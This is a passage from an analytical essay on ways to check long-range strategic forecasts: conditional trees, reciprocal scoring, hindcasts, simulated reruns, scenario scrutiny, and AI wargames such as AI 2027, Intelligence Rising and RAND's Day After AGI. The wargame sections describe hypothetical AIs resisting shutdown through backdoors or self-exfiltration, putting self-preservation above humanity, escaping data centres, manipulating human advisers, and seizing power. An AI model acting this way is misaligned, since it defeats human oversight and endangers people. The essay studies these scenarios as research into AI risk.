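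Suppose a government imposes sanctions on a rival in the hope that it will give up a disputed island within twenty years, and an analyst puts the chance of success at 30 per cent. The analyst can look for an earlier event that would change this estimate, such as the rival's oil revenue falling by a third within three years. Say the analyst thinks this is 40 per cent likely, and would put the chance of success at 48 per cent if it happened and 18 per cent if it didn't. The numbers have to be consistent with the original estimate, and these are:

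0.40 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.192 + 0.108 = 0.30

Each answer can lead to another question. If revenue falls, the analyst might ask whether the rival's main ally will refuse to lend it money by the fifth year, and put the chance of that at 50 per cent. A refusal would raise the chance of success from 48 to 66 per cent, and a loan would lower it to 30. A diagram of these branching questions is called a conditional tree.

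The analyst can also calculate how much a question is worth. Someone who correctly gives an event a 30 per cent chance can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Learning about the oil revenue would bring the expected score down to

0.40 × 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.60 × 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.188,

an improvement of about 0.022, or a tenth of what a perfect indicator would provide. A coup that raised the chance of success to 90 per cent would be bigger news. But if a coup has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, asking about it improves the expected score by less than 0.004.

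The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

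Superforecasters would learn fairly little from even the best of the new questions. The top one, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, provided 6.3 per cent of the maximum possible information. The best of the popular questions provided 0.28 per cent. These figures depend on the superforecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions resolve.

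The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for indicators that might settle a disagreement about the risk from AI. Convergence Analysis notes that experts and superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament failed to converge on that risk after months of debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides the following year. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer. One of the best was expected to close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to concern events after 2030, or how to interpret events before it.

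Interpretation is the weak point of every conditional tree. In the sanctions example, three years of data would show whether oil revenue fell, but not whether the fall made success more likely. A second analyst might also start at 30 per cent but expect a poorer government to hold on to the island to distract its public, and so draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Writing down the numbers beforehand doesn't show which analyst is right, but it makes it harder for either to call every result a success.

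Indicators of catastrophe also produce many false alarms. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, superforecasters who catch half of the events they are watching for will, very roughly, also raise the alarm in 16 per cent of the cases where nothing happens. That estimate is for events with a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. If they were equally accurate about a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance, the probability that an alarm was right would be

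(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 0.03.

Tetlock and colleagues expect the methods that improve forecasts of ordinary events to help less as events get rarer. A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the precaution takes little money or effort. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if early warnings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent.

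### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is one option when nobody can score forecasters against the outcome. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and reward each person for coming close to another group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to aim for the truth should aim for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for everyone to converge on.

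Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer that took no work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) imagines three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie could each answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer zero, they win, and none of them can gain by switching alone. But suppose Anna always does the work and the others know it. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching her, so they have to do the work too. This reasoning assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

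Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, prizes were awarded at random. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the people scored on accuracy, −0.52 for those scored against the panel, and −0.34 for those not scored. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those scored on accuracy did slightly better than those scored against the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51.

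People can evidently make good forecasts when they are rewarded for predicting a panel's forecasts. But the organisers had offered the superforecasters on this panel prizes for being right about the outcomes, so the participants were predicting people who had a direct reason to find the truth. On a question about the next century, the outcome would come too late to reward the panel, so its members would also have to predict somebody else's forecasts.

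A second study came closer to those conditions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster was paid according to how well they predicted the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, without communicating. They judged that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save the most lives, over 40,000 by the end of the year.

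Nobody can observe what would have happened under those policies, but the forecast of total deaths without them could be checked. The median forecast was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. That was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, but two teams can agree closely and still be far from the truth. They had read many of the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could make the same mistakes without communicating. Their ranking of the policies might still be sound. Later studies support the low ranks they gave contact tracing and bans on large gatherings, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the most effective single policy.

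Forecasters who know something that others don't may have a reason not to report it, because doing so could move them away from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues reply that useful information is unlikely to stay private when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This argument works for an article but not for an unpopular judgement, which everyone on the other team may have considered and rejected. After the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually something close to it.

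The choice of panel can also decide the answer. A concerned expert asked to predict the sceptical forecasters' median on AI would score well by answering about 0.12 per cent, even while believing the figure is 20 per cent. The high score would show that the expert understands the sceptics well. Reciprocal scoring may give people a reason to work hard on a distant question, but someone must first decide which panel's judgement is worth predicting.

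### Old cases with the ending removed

A hindcast is a forecast about a past case, made without knowledge of how it ended. It is the only way to score a 25-year forecast in an afternoon. The organisers could describe a dispute as it stood in 1950, ask a strategist to forecast what had happened by 1975, and then reveal the answer. They could repeat this with hundreds of cases, so the strategist could learn from each one before attempting the next.

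Most people who know enough history to judge such a case well also know how it ended. Removing the names helps only if the case is obscure. People who remember the result tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they can't forget it at will. The choice of case may also give the answer away, because someone asked about a quiet border town in 1913 will guess that something happened there. Organisers can reduce this problem by picking cases at random, including many in which nothing happened.

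Sealed archives allow a test that doesn't depend on people's memories. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians state what they expect unopened files to contain and how confident they are, then score themselves when the files are released. They argue that historians already make such predictions without admitting it. At least one historian had concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt effectively settled the question of Britain's First World War debts in 1940. Documents found later showed that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

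They also suggest tournaments in which organisers choose newly released documents, give participants some context, and ask them to predict what the documents show. A project with the same title, *Predicting the Past*, plans to test up to 300 such predictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt. Gill and colleagues hope to learn whether historians who use many ideas do better than those with one grand theory, as forecasters who use many ideas have. But archives contain evidence only of what people did and wrote. A historian might correctly predict the minutes of every Soviet meeting and still be wrong about whether a gentler American policy would have worked.

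A language model trained on text from 2026 may recall the answer to a question about 2025 while appearing to reason its way to it. Web search causes a similar problem because pages change after the event. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a set of 1,417 past questions with a fixed collection of 15 million documents, so that models could do research without seeing anything later. The test is fair for models whose training data ended before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, with data up to January 2026, showed signs of knowing the answers, so Liptay and colleagues could not evaluate it.

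A set of questions therefore goes out of date as new models arrive, and researchers can test the newest models only on very recent events. To test a model on a 25-year hindcast, they would need one trained only on text at least 25 years old. Much less of that text exists, and introductions and footnotes added to it later could reveal what happened.

For short-range forecasts, the advantage of hindcasts is that researchers can run many of them. FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, compared two forecasting systems on 1,810 questions and found that one led the other by 0.010 in Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. With a few dozen questions, almost any two competent systems would be statistically tied.

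### Histories that can be rerun

After an intelligence failure, reviewers may conclude that the analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions. Organisations turn many such counterfactual claims into rules for the future. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that these lessons are usually right. IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research, set up the FOCUS programme to find methods for drawing more accurate lessons.

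Because nobody can rerun real history, the programme used complex simulations, including the world of a computer game. Organisers can save the state of play, change one decision and let events continue. Suppose a city's ruler signs a treaty and the city survives. The organisers could remove the treaty and rerun events from that point a hundred times. If the city falls in 70 of those runs, a forecaster who put the chance of its fall without the treaty at 70 per cent was right. A single rerun would not be enough to judge the treaty, just as one rerun of the 1980s would not settle the argument about Osirak.

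Hundreds of people made forecasts in FOCUS. IARPA reports that the programme helped analysts answer questions about how history would have changed if someone had acted differently, but its summary gives no scores. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) offer some support in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, where they mention that research on counterfactuals in simulated worlds has reinforced earlier findings that top forecasters are surprisingly well calibrated. This makes it plausible that some people can reason well about counterfactuals, at least in a game.

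The more recent *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The models read a report on the world at turn 60 and forecast its state up to 210 turns later. In some tests, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, gave one civilisation 500 gold or changed its government to a republic, and ran the altered world. All nine models they compared made better forecasts when told about the change, though the average gain in Brier score was at most 0.062.

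The same models did poorly at long range even without changes. Their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than answering 50 per cent every time. They could read the reports almost perfectly, so the errors came from forecasting. Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The benchmark scores each forecast against a single run, so luck still affects the result. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times in future. It is also unclear how far skill in Freeciv carries over to real strategy. Across 30 models, scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on real-world questions. But the computer opponents in Freeciv follow fixed rules, whereas a real government may change its behaviour because of what it expects a strategist to do.

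For real history, Scoblic and colleagues settle for what they call a silver standard. They ask how much a different past would change what analysts believe now. Drawing on interviews with 15 experts and wide reading, they described four American schools of thought about China and estimated the probabilities each would give to future events. They estimated that the school keenest on Taiwan spending more on defence would put the chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years at 39 per cent, or 32 per cent if Taiwan had spent more in the past. If the estimates of people's beliefs are right, this method can show them that a decision they have argued over for years makes little difference by their own reckoning, though it can't show what China would have done.

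### Writing the story out

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, recommends a check for policy proposals that needs fewer resources. Anyone with a proposal should write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests. Being unable to write such a story is a serious warning. A proposal that passes this check has met a minimum standard but may still be bad.

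The exercise changed one of their own plans. They had wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this out, they realised neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it.

AI Futures Project's example of a policy that fails is AI liability law, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In the example, set in 2027 like their scenario, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do AI research fifty times faster, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but would give up its lead by shutting the system down. AI Futures Project grants that liability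 may have prevented some risky products earlier, but sees no way for it to resolve this dilemma. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that fears losing the race, and there may be no working courts after a catastrophe.

A defender of liability could object that this story assumes the wrong danger. If the main threat is criminals misusing AI, courts will still be there afterwards, and developers who expect to pay damages will take more care. AI Futures Project accepts that someone may hold this view, and replies that the two sides can then discuss which future is more likely. It also accepts that liability could be a useful part of a larger package, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. In that case, it suggests asking how much one had to change the most likely story before the policy made a difference.

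The example also leaves out anything that could have happened before its story starts. A law passed in 2026 might have led insurers to demand better safety tests, so that by 2027 OpenBrain knew more about Agent-4's goals. Somebody else could write that version, but the method provides no way to tell which version is more plausible.

The writer therefore judges plausibility and also decides what every opponent does. Someone who likes a policy can have the rival government give in at the right moment without noticing that this favours the policy. A commenter on the essay thought that writers should assume a government follows its interests only if it has reliably done so before. In the commenter's view, a public insult from China's leader could greatly change American policy on AI while leaving America's incentives basically the same. AI Futures Project relies on outside reviewers to catch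 such problems, and on exercises in which other people play the opponents.

Detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. AI Futures Project warns that writers may become attached to the future they have described, and recommends policies that would work in many other futures. But nobody can write a scenario for every possible future. Convergence Analysis describes a study of AI's future with 14 uncertain factors, which can combine to give 15,116,544 scenarios. The researchers used a survey of experts to reduce these to four, so the selection still depends on how well the experts can forecast.

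Scrutinizing scenarios is therefore much better at finding a policy's faults than at showing that the policy will work. A policy that depends on a missing technology, or on an ally with no reason to cooperate, has a real fault that others can see once someone points it out.

### The same checks in philosophy

Reciprocal scoring is easy to set up for a philosophical question. Two panels of philosophers could predict each other's median confidence that taking one box is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements of which explanations are insightful, and philosophers could do the same with arguments. But the method starts with people who have proved accurate on questions with known answers, and philosophy has few such questions. It also requires everyone to expect careful work to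 lead to the same answer. A committed two-boxer would probably predict that the other panel was divided, and could earn a high score without learning anything about which choice is right.

A conditional tree needs an event that would change someone's mind. For some questions about animal minds, this might be a discovery about the brain. No experiment would change anyone's mind about Newcomb's problem, so the branches would have to be about arguments, such as whether somebody finds a contradiction in the case for taking both boxes by 2030. Such a branch could help philosophers plan their work, but unless the contradiction was a matter of formal logic, they might disagree about whether anyone had found it.

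Philosophers could also try hindcasts. Someone who had never studied the theory of knowledge could read the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and look for a counterexample like the stopped clock. A language model trained only on text from before 1900 could try the same. This would test whether the person or model could anticipate the arguments that later persuaded philosophers, which seems a useful skill. It would not show that the philosophers were right to be persuaded, whereas a hindcast about a war can be checked against what happened in the war.

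Rerunning simulated histories would lose the most, because a simulation can show which side wins a war but not which ethical theory is true.

Scenario scrutiny is the check most like what philosophers do when they test a principle against a case, such as the million people in torment. The case doesn't have to be plausible, because a principle meant to hold everywhere can fail in a situation that will never arise. Philosophers therefore don't have to judge how likely the case is, which is the hardest part of scrutinising a strategist's scenario. But no later event will show whether a philosopher's reaction to a case was correct, whereas a strategist who writes that an ally will honour a treaty may one day find out whether it does.

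## How a tabletop exercise works, and the one built around AI 2027

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a written scenario, different people decide what each government and company does. The organisers keep a good deal of control, since they choose where the story begins, who takes part and how to determine the outcome of each move.

### From the question to the discussion

Organisers start with the question they want the exercise to answer, because the rest of the design depends on it. To find out whether a treaty could survive a change of president, for example, they would need an election in the game and some way for players to cheat on the treaty.

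Next they write a starting scenario with enough facts for the players to act on. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the race to build advanced AI, these facts include a "technology tree", a diagram of which discoveries must come before others. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules.

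The players then take roles. Intelligence Rising has four teams, usually of two or three people: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The designers tried other teams in early games, but those that neither developed advanced AI nor governed the developers rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out keeps the game manageable, but it also prevents players from discovering a way for a smaller country or a protest movement to make a difference.

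In each turn, the teams negotiate, and then each team chooses two policies, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among projects. The limit of two forces players to decide what matters most. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's, and they may keep a move secret. For instance, Microsoft's players might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities and continue the research in private.

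The facilitator then adjudicates all the moves together. Each team has a budget and scores for hard, soft and cyber power, which the facilitator uses to decide whether, say, a cyberattack succeeds. Much still depends on the facilitator's on-the-spot judgement, and different facilitators have handled the nationalisation of a company differently.

When a team builds radically transformative AI, a dice roll typically decides whether it is safe. Teams that finish on the same turn roll separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent when one team finishes alone, but 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, when three finish together. The designers may be right that a crowded race is more dangerous, but they built that assumption into the rules.

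At the end, the players drop their roles and talk about what happened. Their moves often don't show why they made them, so this discussion is the organisers' best chance to learn how they were thinking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which the facilitator finishes by asking players to reassess their first responses. In some runs, players also consider what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

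### Training, exploring and testing

People run these exercises for three purposes, and each calls for different evidence.

To show that an exercise trains its players, organisers would have to compare the players' later decisions with those of similar people who hadn't played. Usually they have only the players' impressions. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, somebody who had played an AI Futures Project wargame for more than six hours and another game for an hour and a half thought they had maybe learned about as much from each. The same player wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of relying on the game master's hurried rulings. If players can't trust the rulings, they may have learned things from them that aren't true.

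An exercise can also turn up possibilities that the organisers hadn't thought of. A single game is enough, because the claim is only that something could happen. But a possibility that never comes up may still be real. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4, the dangerous system in the story, doesn't do more to protect itself in the ending where humans shut it down. For example, it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal a copy of it. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far and replied that none of it had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

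Testing is more demanding, because a test must be able to show that a claim is wrong or that a person decided badly. To test a claim, organisers need to say beforehand what they expect, run the game several times and change one condition. To test a person, they need a standard for good and bad decisions, and a record of what the person decided and knew at the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes both kinds of test. Her "alternative conditions" games vary the situation to see how decisions change, and her "evaluation" games judge players' actions against a standard.

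These purposes can conflict. If a facilitator gives a struggling player a hint, the exercise may become better training but useless as a test.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a four-hour tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people, according to its *About Us* page. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

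The AI 2027 exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy and is running its own version. AI Futures Project chose this date because it thinks later events in the story don't feel anywhere close to robust predictions. It also thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then and that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. Some newer versions begin in 2028, 2029 or 2030, but still a few months before AI automates AI research. Every version starts too late for the players to consider whether anyone should build such a system.

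In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the exercise one afternoon with about a dozen people. One player represented the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third all of the world's AI safety organisations and researchers. Other games have had players for China, Europe and the heads of AI companies. A facilitator from the team guided the discussion. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in the scenario.

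Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity. In another game, the player drew the AI's goals from a range of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Kokotajlo also mentions games in which the player chose them, so the procedure seems to vary.

The odds on those dice strongly affect how often each ending occurs. Suppose the AI is misaligned in 60 per cent of games and takes over in three-quarters of those, so that 45 per cent of all games end in takeover. If the organisers lowered the chance of misalignment to 20 per cent, takeovers would fall to 15 per cent of games without any player acting differently. The figure worth recording would be the share of misaligned games that end in takeover, because it depends on what the players do.

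Adler also notes that he isn't a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. If the humans can't stop an AI played by an ordinary person, they would presumably do no better against a cleverer one, provided the facilitator hasn't been too generous about what the AI can do. If they do stop it, that is weaker evidence, because the person playing the AI may just have missed something. Another commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested having an online crowd play the AI together. A crowd could at least consider more options than one person can.

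### What a hundred games produced

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say they had no particular ending in mind. After finishing the ending in which the race continues, they wrote the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful possibility as well.

By July 2026 the total had reached about 100, Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Players get six or seven turns, which cover about a year, and the organisers tell them to do what they think their actor would realistically do. Games usually turn out much like the scenario. The United States races China, American companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to realise what is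 happening, and the public gets angry but achieves little. By the end, people have put superintelligent AIs in charge of more and more in order to beat their rivals, so the AIs could easily take over if they are misaligned.

Kokotajlo says the resemblance to *AI 2027* is no coincidence, since some of the games were part of the research for it. Later games can't independently confirm the scenario either, because most of them start from its premises. A better test would give the same roles to people who hadn't read the scenario and start them from a different forecast, with slower AI progress and no theft by China.

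The games produce situations that a single author might not have invented. In one game, AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they couldn't be confident of aligning the next generation, and recommended a pause. The human chief executives told them to go faster because otherwise a competitor would win. In another, misaligned AIs slowed their research because they didn't know how to make their successors share their goals.

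Heads of government also reverse course in many games, though not most. After an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre, the United States and China agree to shut everything down, usually too late. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that options that look politically impossible today may become available in a crisis. But the players faced no voters or shareholders, so their agreement is better evidence that a shutdown looks sensible to people in that situation than that real leaders would manage one.

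About four games in a hundred ended in the same unusual position. An international body had closed most of the data centres and was planning how to proceed safely, one or both of the great powers had a small secret project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops to avoid the police. Each time, the session ran out before a winner emerged. This suggests that such a situation could happen, but not that it is likely.

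Around ten games have started from Plan A, the team's proposal for a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and can verify. The organisers stipulate that both countries have informally agreed to try something like it, and the players work out the details. These games have gone much better on average, although reaching that informal agreement may be the hardest part. The team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

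The failures are more informative. In one recent game, the players limited the computing power available for AI development but didn't require companies to reveal what they were doing with it. Because the limit was so crude, they kept tightening it, and few people could work with advanced AIs on making them safe. After several years they had made little progress on safety. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, AI development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this has happened roughly twice. It supports the view he had argued for, that a slowdown needs full transparency about research. Some of his co-authors had thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. Two games can hardly settle that dispute, and neither tried ordinary audits.

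Bad reasoning is hard to identify in this exercise because the organisers asked for realistic behaviour. Players whose chief executives ignored their own AIs' warnings may have reasoned badly, or they may have played the part well because they expect real executives to be that reckless. The organisers could tell the difference by having players write down each turn what their actor would do and what they themselves would advise. Nothing in the organisers' and players' descriptions suggests that anybody does this or grades the players in any other way. Kokotajlo gives his counts from memory and has forgotten the details of some games.

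Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat the exercise. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, AI Futures Project looked for a developer to build an online version. One interested reader asked where the rules were and said the published summary contained "precious little mechanical information". The team hoped millions of people would eventually play the online game, with language models in the other roles. That would produce far more runs and a written record of every move, but the models would make many of the decisions.

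### Two games with opposite endings

One participant described playing two versions of the exercise that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American government was much more worried and more competent than players expected the real one to be. The simulated government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

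In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as players expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes the difference to what each country could fall back on if talks failed. The United States could win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they feared opposing the United States. In the second game, China was worried but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and indifferent to the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. China had little time, since the game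 began about nine months before superintelligence.

These games don't establish that American concern matters and Chinese concern doesn't. The standard games provide a rough baseline, in which neither government is especially worried or competent and things often go badly. The result was still bad when China was more worried and more competent, but good when the United States was. Because both traits changed together, the games can't show which of them mattered. If the first game followed the usual rules for Plan A, China was also willing to negotiate from the start, so two roles had changed. The AI's goals may have differed as well.

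There was also only one game of each kind. Suppose it makes no difference which government is worried, and the humans win half the time. They would still win the first game and lose the second in a quarter of pairs. If instead they win 80 per cent of games with a worried America and 20 per cent with a worried China, the same pair of results has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who began by thinking these two hypotheses equally likely should now give the second a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25), or about 72 per cent. The organisers would learn much more from ten new groups for each version, with players assigned at random and the same AI goals every time.

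The argument about bargaining power is more useful than the score because people can examine it without trusting the game. A critic might object that an American government wouldn't stay indifferent for nine months while watching its own AIs misbehave. That indifference is an assumption about one of the roles, and another game could vary it.

The second game also produced ideas that don't depend on who won. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour. The AIs also gained influence by exploiting conflicts between the humans they advised, though the participant wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive. Missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If a month's output equals 3 per cent of the world's stock of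 chips, it equals 12 per cent of what is left after three-quarters of the stock is destroyed.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. At least 39 games included people who were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

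To draw lessons from the games, each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and behaviour. A colleague who hadn't run any games then led a session in which the facilitators grouped the answers. The organisers had encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game, but they did so for only 17. For the other 26, they relied largely on memory and, in some cases, a report written for the client.

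Twelve patterns recurred in the games. When research was public, technology companies almost always ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it until the end, or tried to get others to pay for it. Spying was widespread, and in most games teams secretly broke their promises while denouncing others for doing the same. Companies usually sided with their own governments. As Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, and agreements made in a hurry near the end often broke down.

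These patterns are hard to weigh without numbers. "Often" and "in quite a few games" could mean 10 games or 30, and the facilitators probably remembered dull games less well. They had discussed their games with each other for years, so their lists weren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the facilitators had helped design the game and may have pushed its stories in particular directions.

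Some of the patterns follow partly from the rules. The facilitators report that companies' progress outpaces governments in most games, but they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments take the initiative. The result still depends on the players, since a government could act early. The games show that most governments didn't, or didn't do enough, even when the people playing them knew a lot about AI.

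Running the games made the facilitators more willing to accept China "winning" the race, a change the rules don't explain. This was especially true under an agreement that guaranteed the independence of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for both democracies and other governments, as critical to success.

The facilitators come closer than AI Futures Project to describing bad reasoning. They observed that policies were usually reactive and often short-sighted. Most players didn't seem to notice that their early choices would limit what anyone could do once radically transformative AI arrived. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. Somebody could turn these observations into a standard by asking, for example, whether a player who proposed a policy had said what it would lead to two turns later.

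Nobody did this for individual players. The form covered the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but not the reasons behind decisions. The criticisms are therefore the facilitators' general impressions after the games. As with the reckless chief executives, a player who gives a president short-sighted policies may be portraying presidents accurately. The facilitators did notice some failures of portrayal. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

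### The day after AGI

RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of departments and agencies work out what to recommend to the president. Between 10 and 16 people take part for two hours without preparation, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser.

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of the scenario *Robot Insurgency*, the first of them in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Of the 50 participants, 7 were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend such meetings, 10 were current or former government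 staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had no senior officials, and 9 of its 12 players were junior analysts.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw little chance of doing both. They therefore asked for a way to identify an attacker quickly, a private channel to Beijing set up in advance, and plans for shutting down dangerous machines. They also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

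All four groups reached these conclusions despite their different backgrounds, so the conclusions are less likely to reflect the habits of one profession. But the designers hid the attacker's identity and asked the players who was responsible, so the players could be expected to want to know. The set-up does less to explain the requests for a channel to Beijing and for shutdown plans.

The exercise has no live opponent, and the second turn is written in advance, so players' decisions in the first turn can't change what happens in the second. This makes the exercise closer to what Wong calls planning than to a wargame. It can show what officials would want to have ready, but not whether their response would work. RAND plans to give some future groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly, to test how much it helps them.

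Of the three designs, this one gives players the clearest opportunity to recognise a mistake. A player who recommended mobilising against China in the first turn would learn in the second that China hadn't done it, and the facilitator would ask them to reconsider. This wouldn't prove they had reasoned badly, because China might have been the best guess on the evidence. It would be fairer to judge them on whether they had asked how strong the evidence was and looked for measures that would be right in either case before risking a war.

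RAND's notetakers listened for the issues that players raised and the tools and plans they wanted, and the published findings describe the group rather than individuals. The organisers could easily have asked each player in the first turn for the probability that China, terrorists or a rogue AI was to blame, then calculated a Brier score. But RAND's designers chose the culprit, so the score would have measured how well each player guessed what the designers had in mind.

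## When a game result tells us something about the world

The designers, umpires and players of a game all affect its result, so anyone drawing a lesson from it has to ask whether the same thing would have happened outside the room. Suppose a navy is choosing between two routes for relieving a besieged island. Its staff play out both, the fleet gets through by the southern one, and the admiral adopts that plan. Moving from "this strategy won the game" to "this strategy is good" requires four premises:

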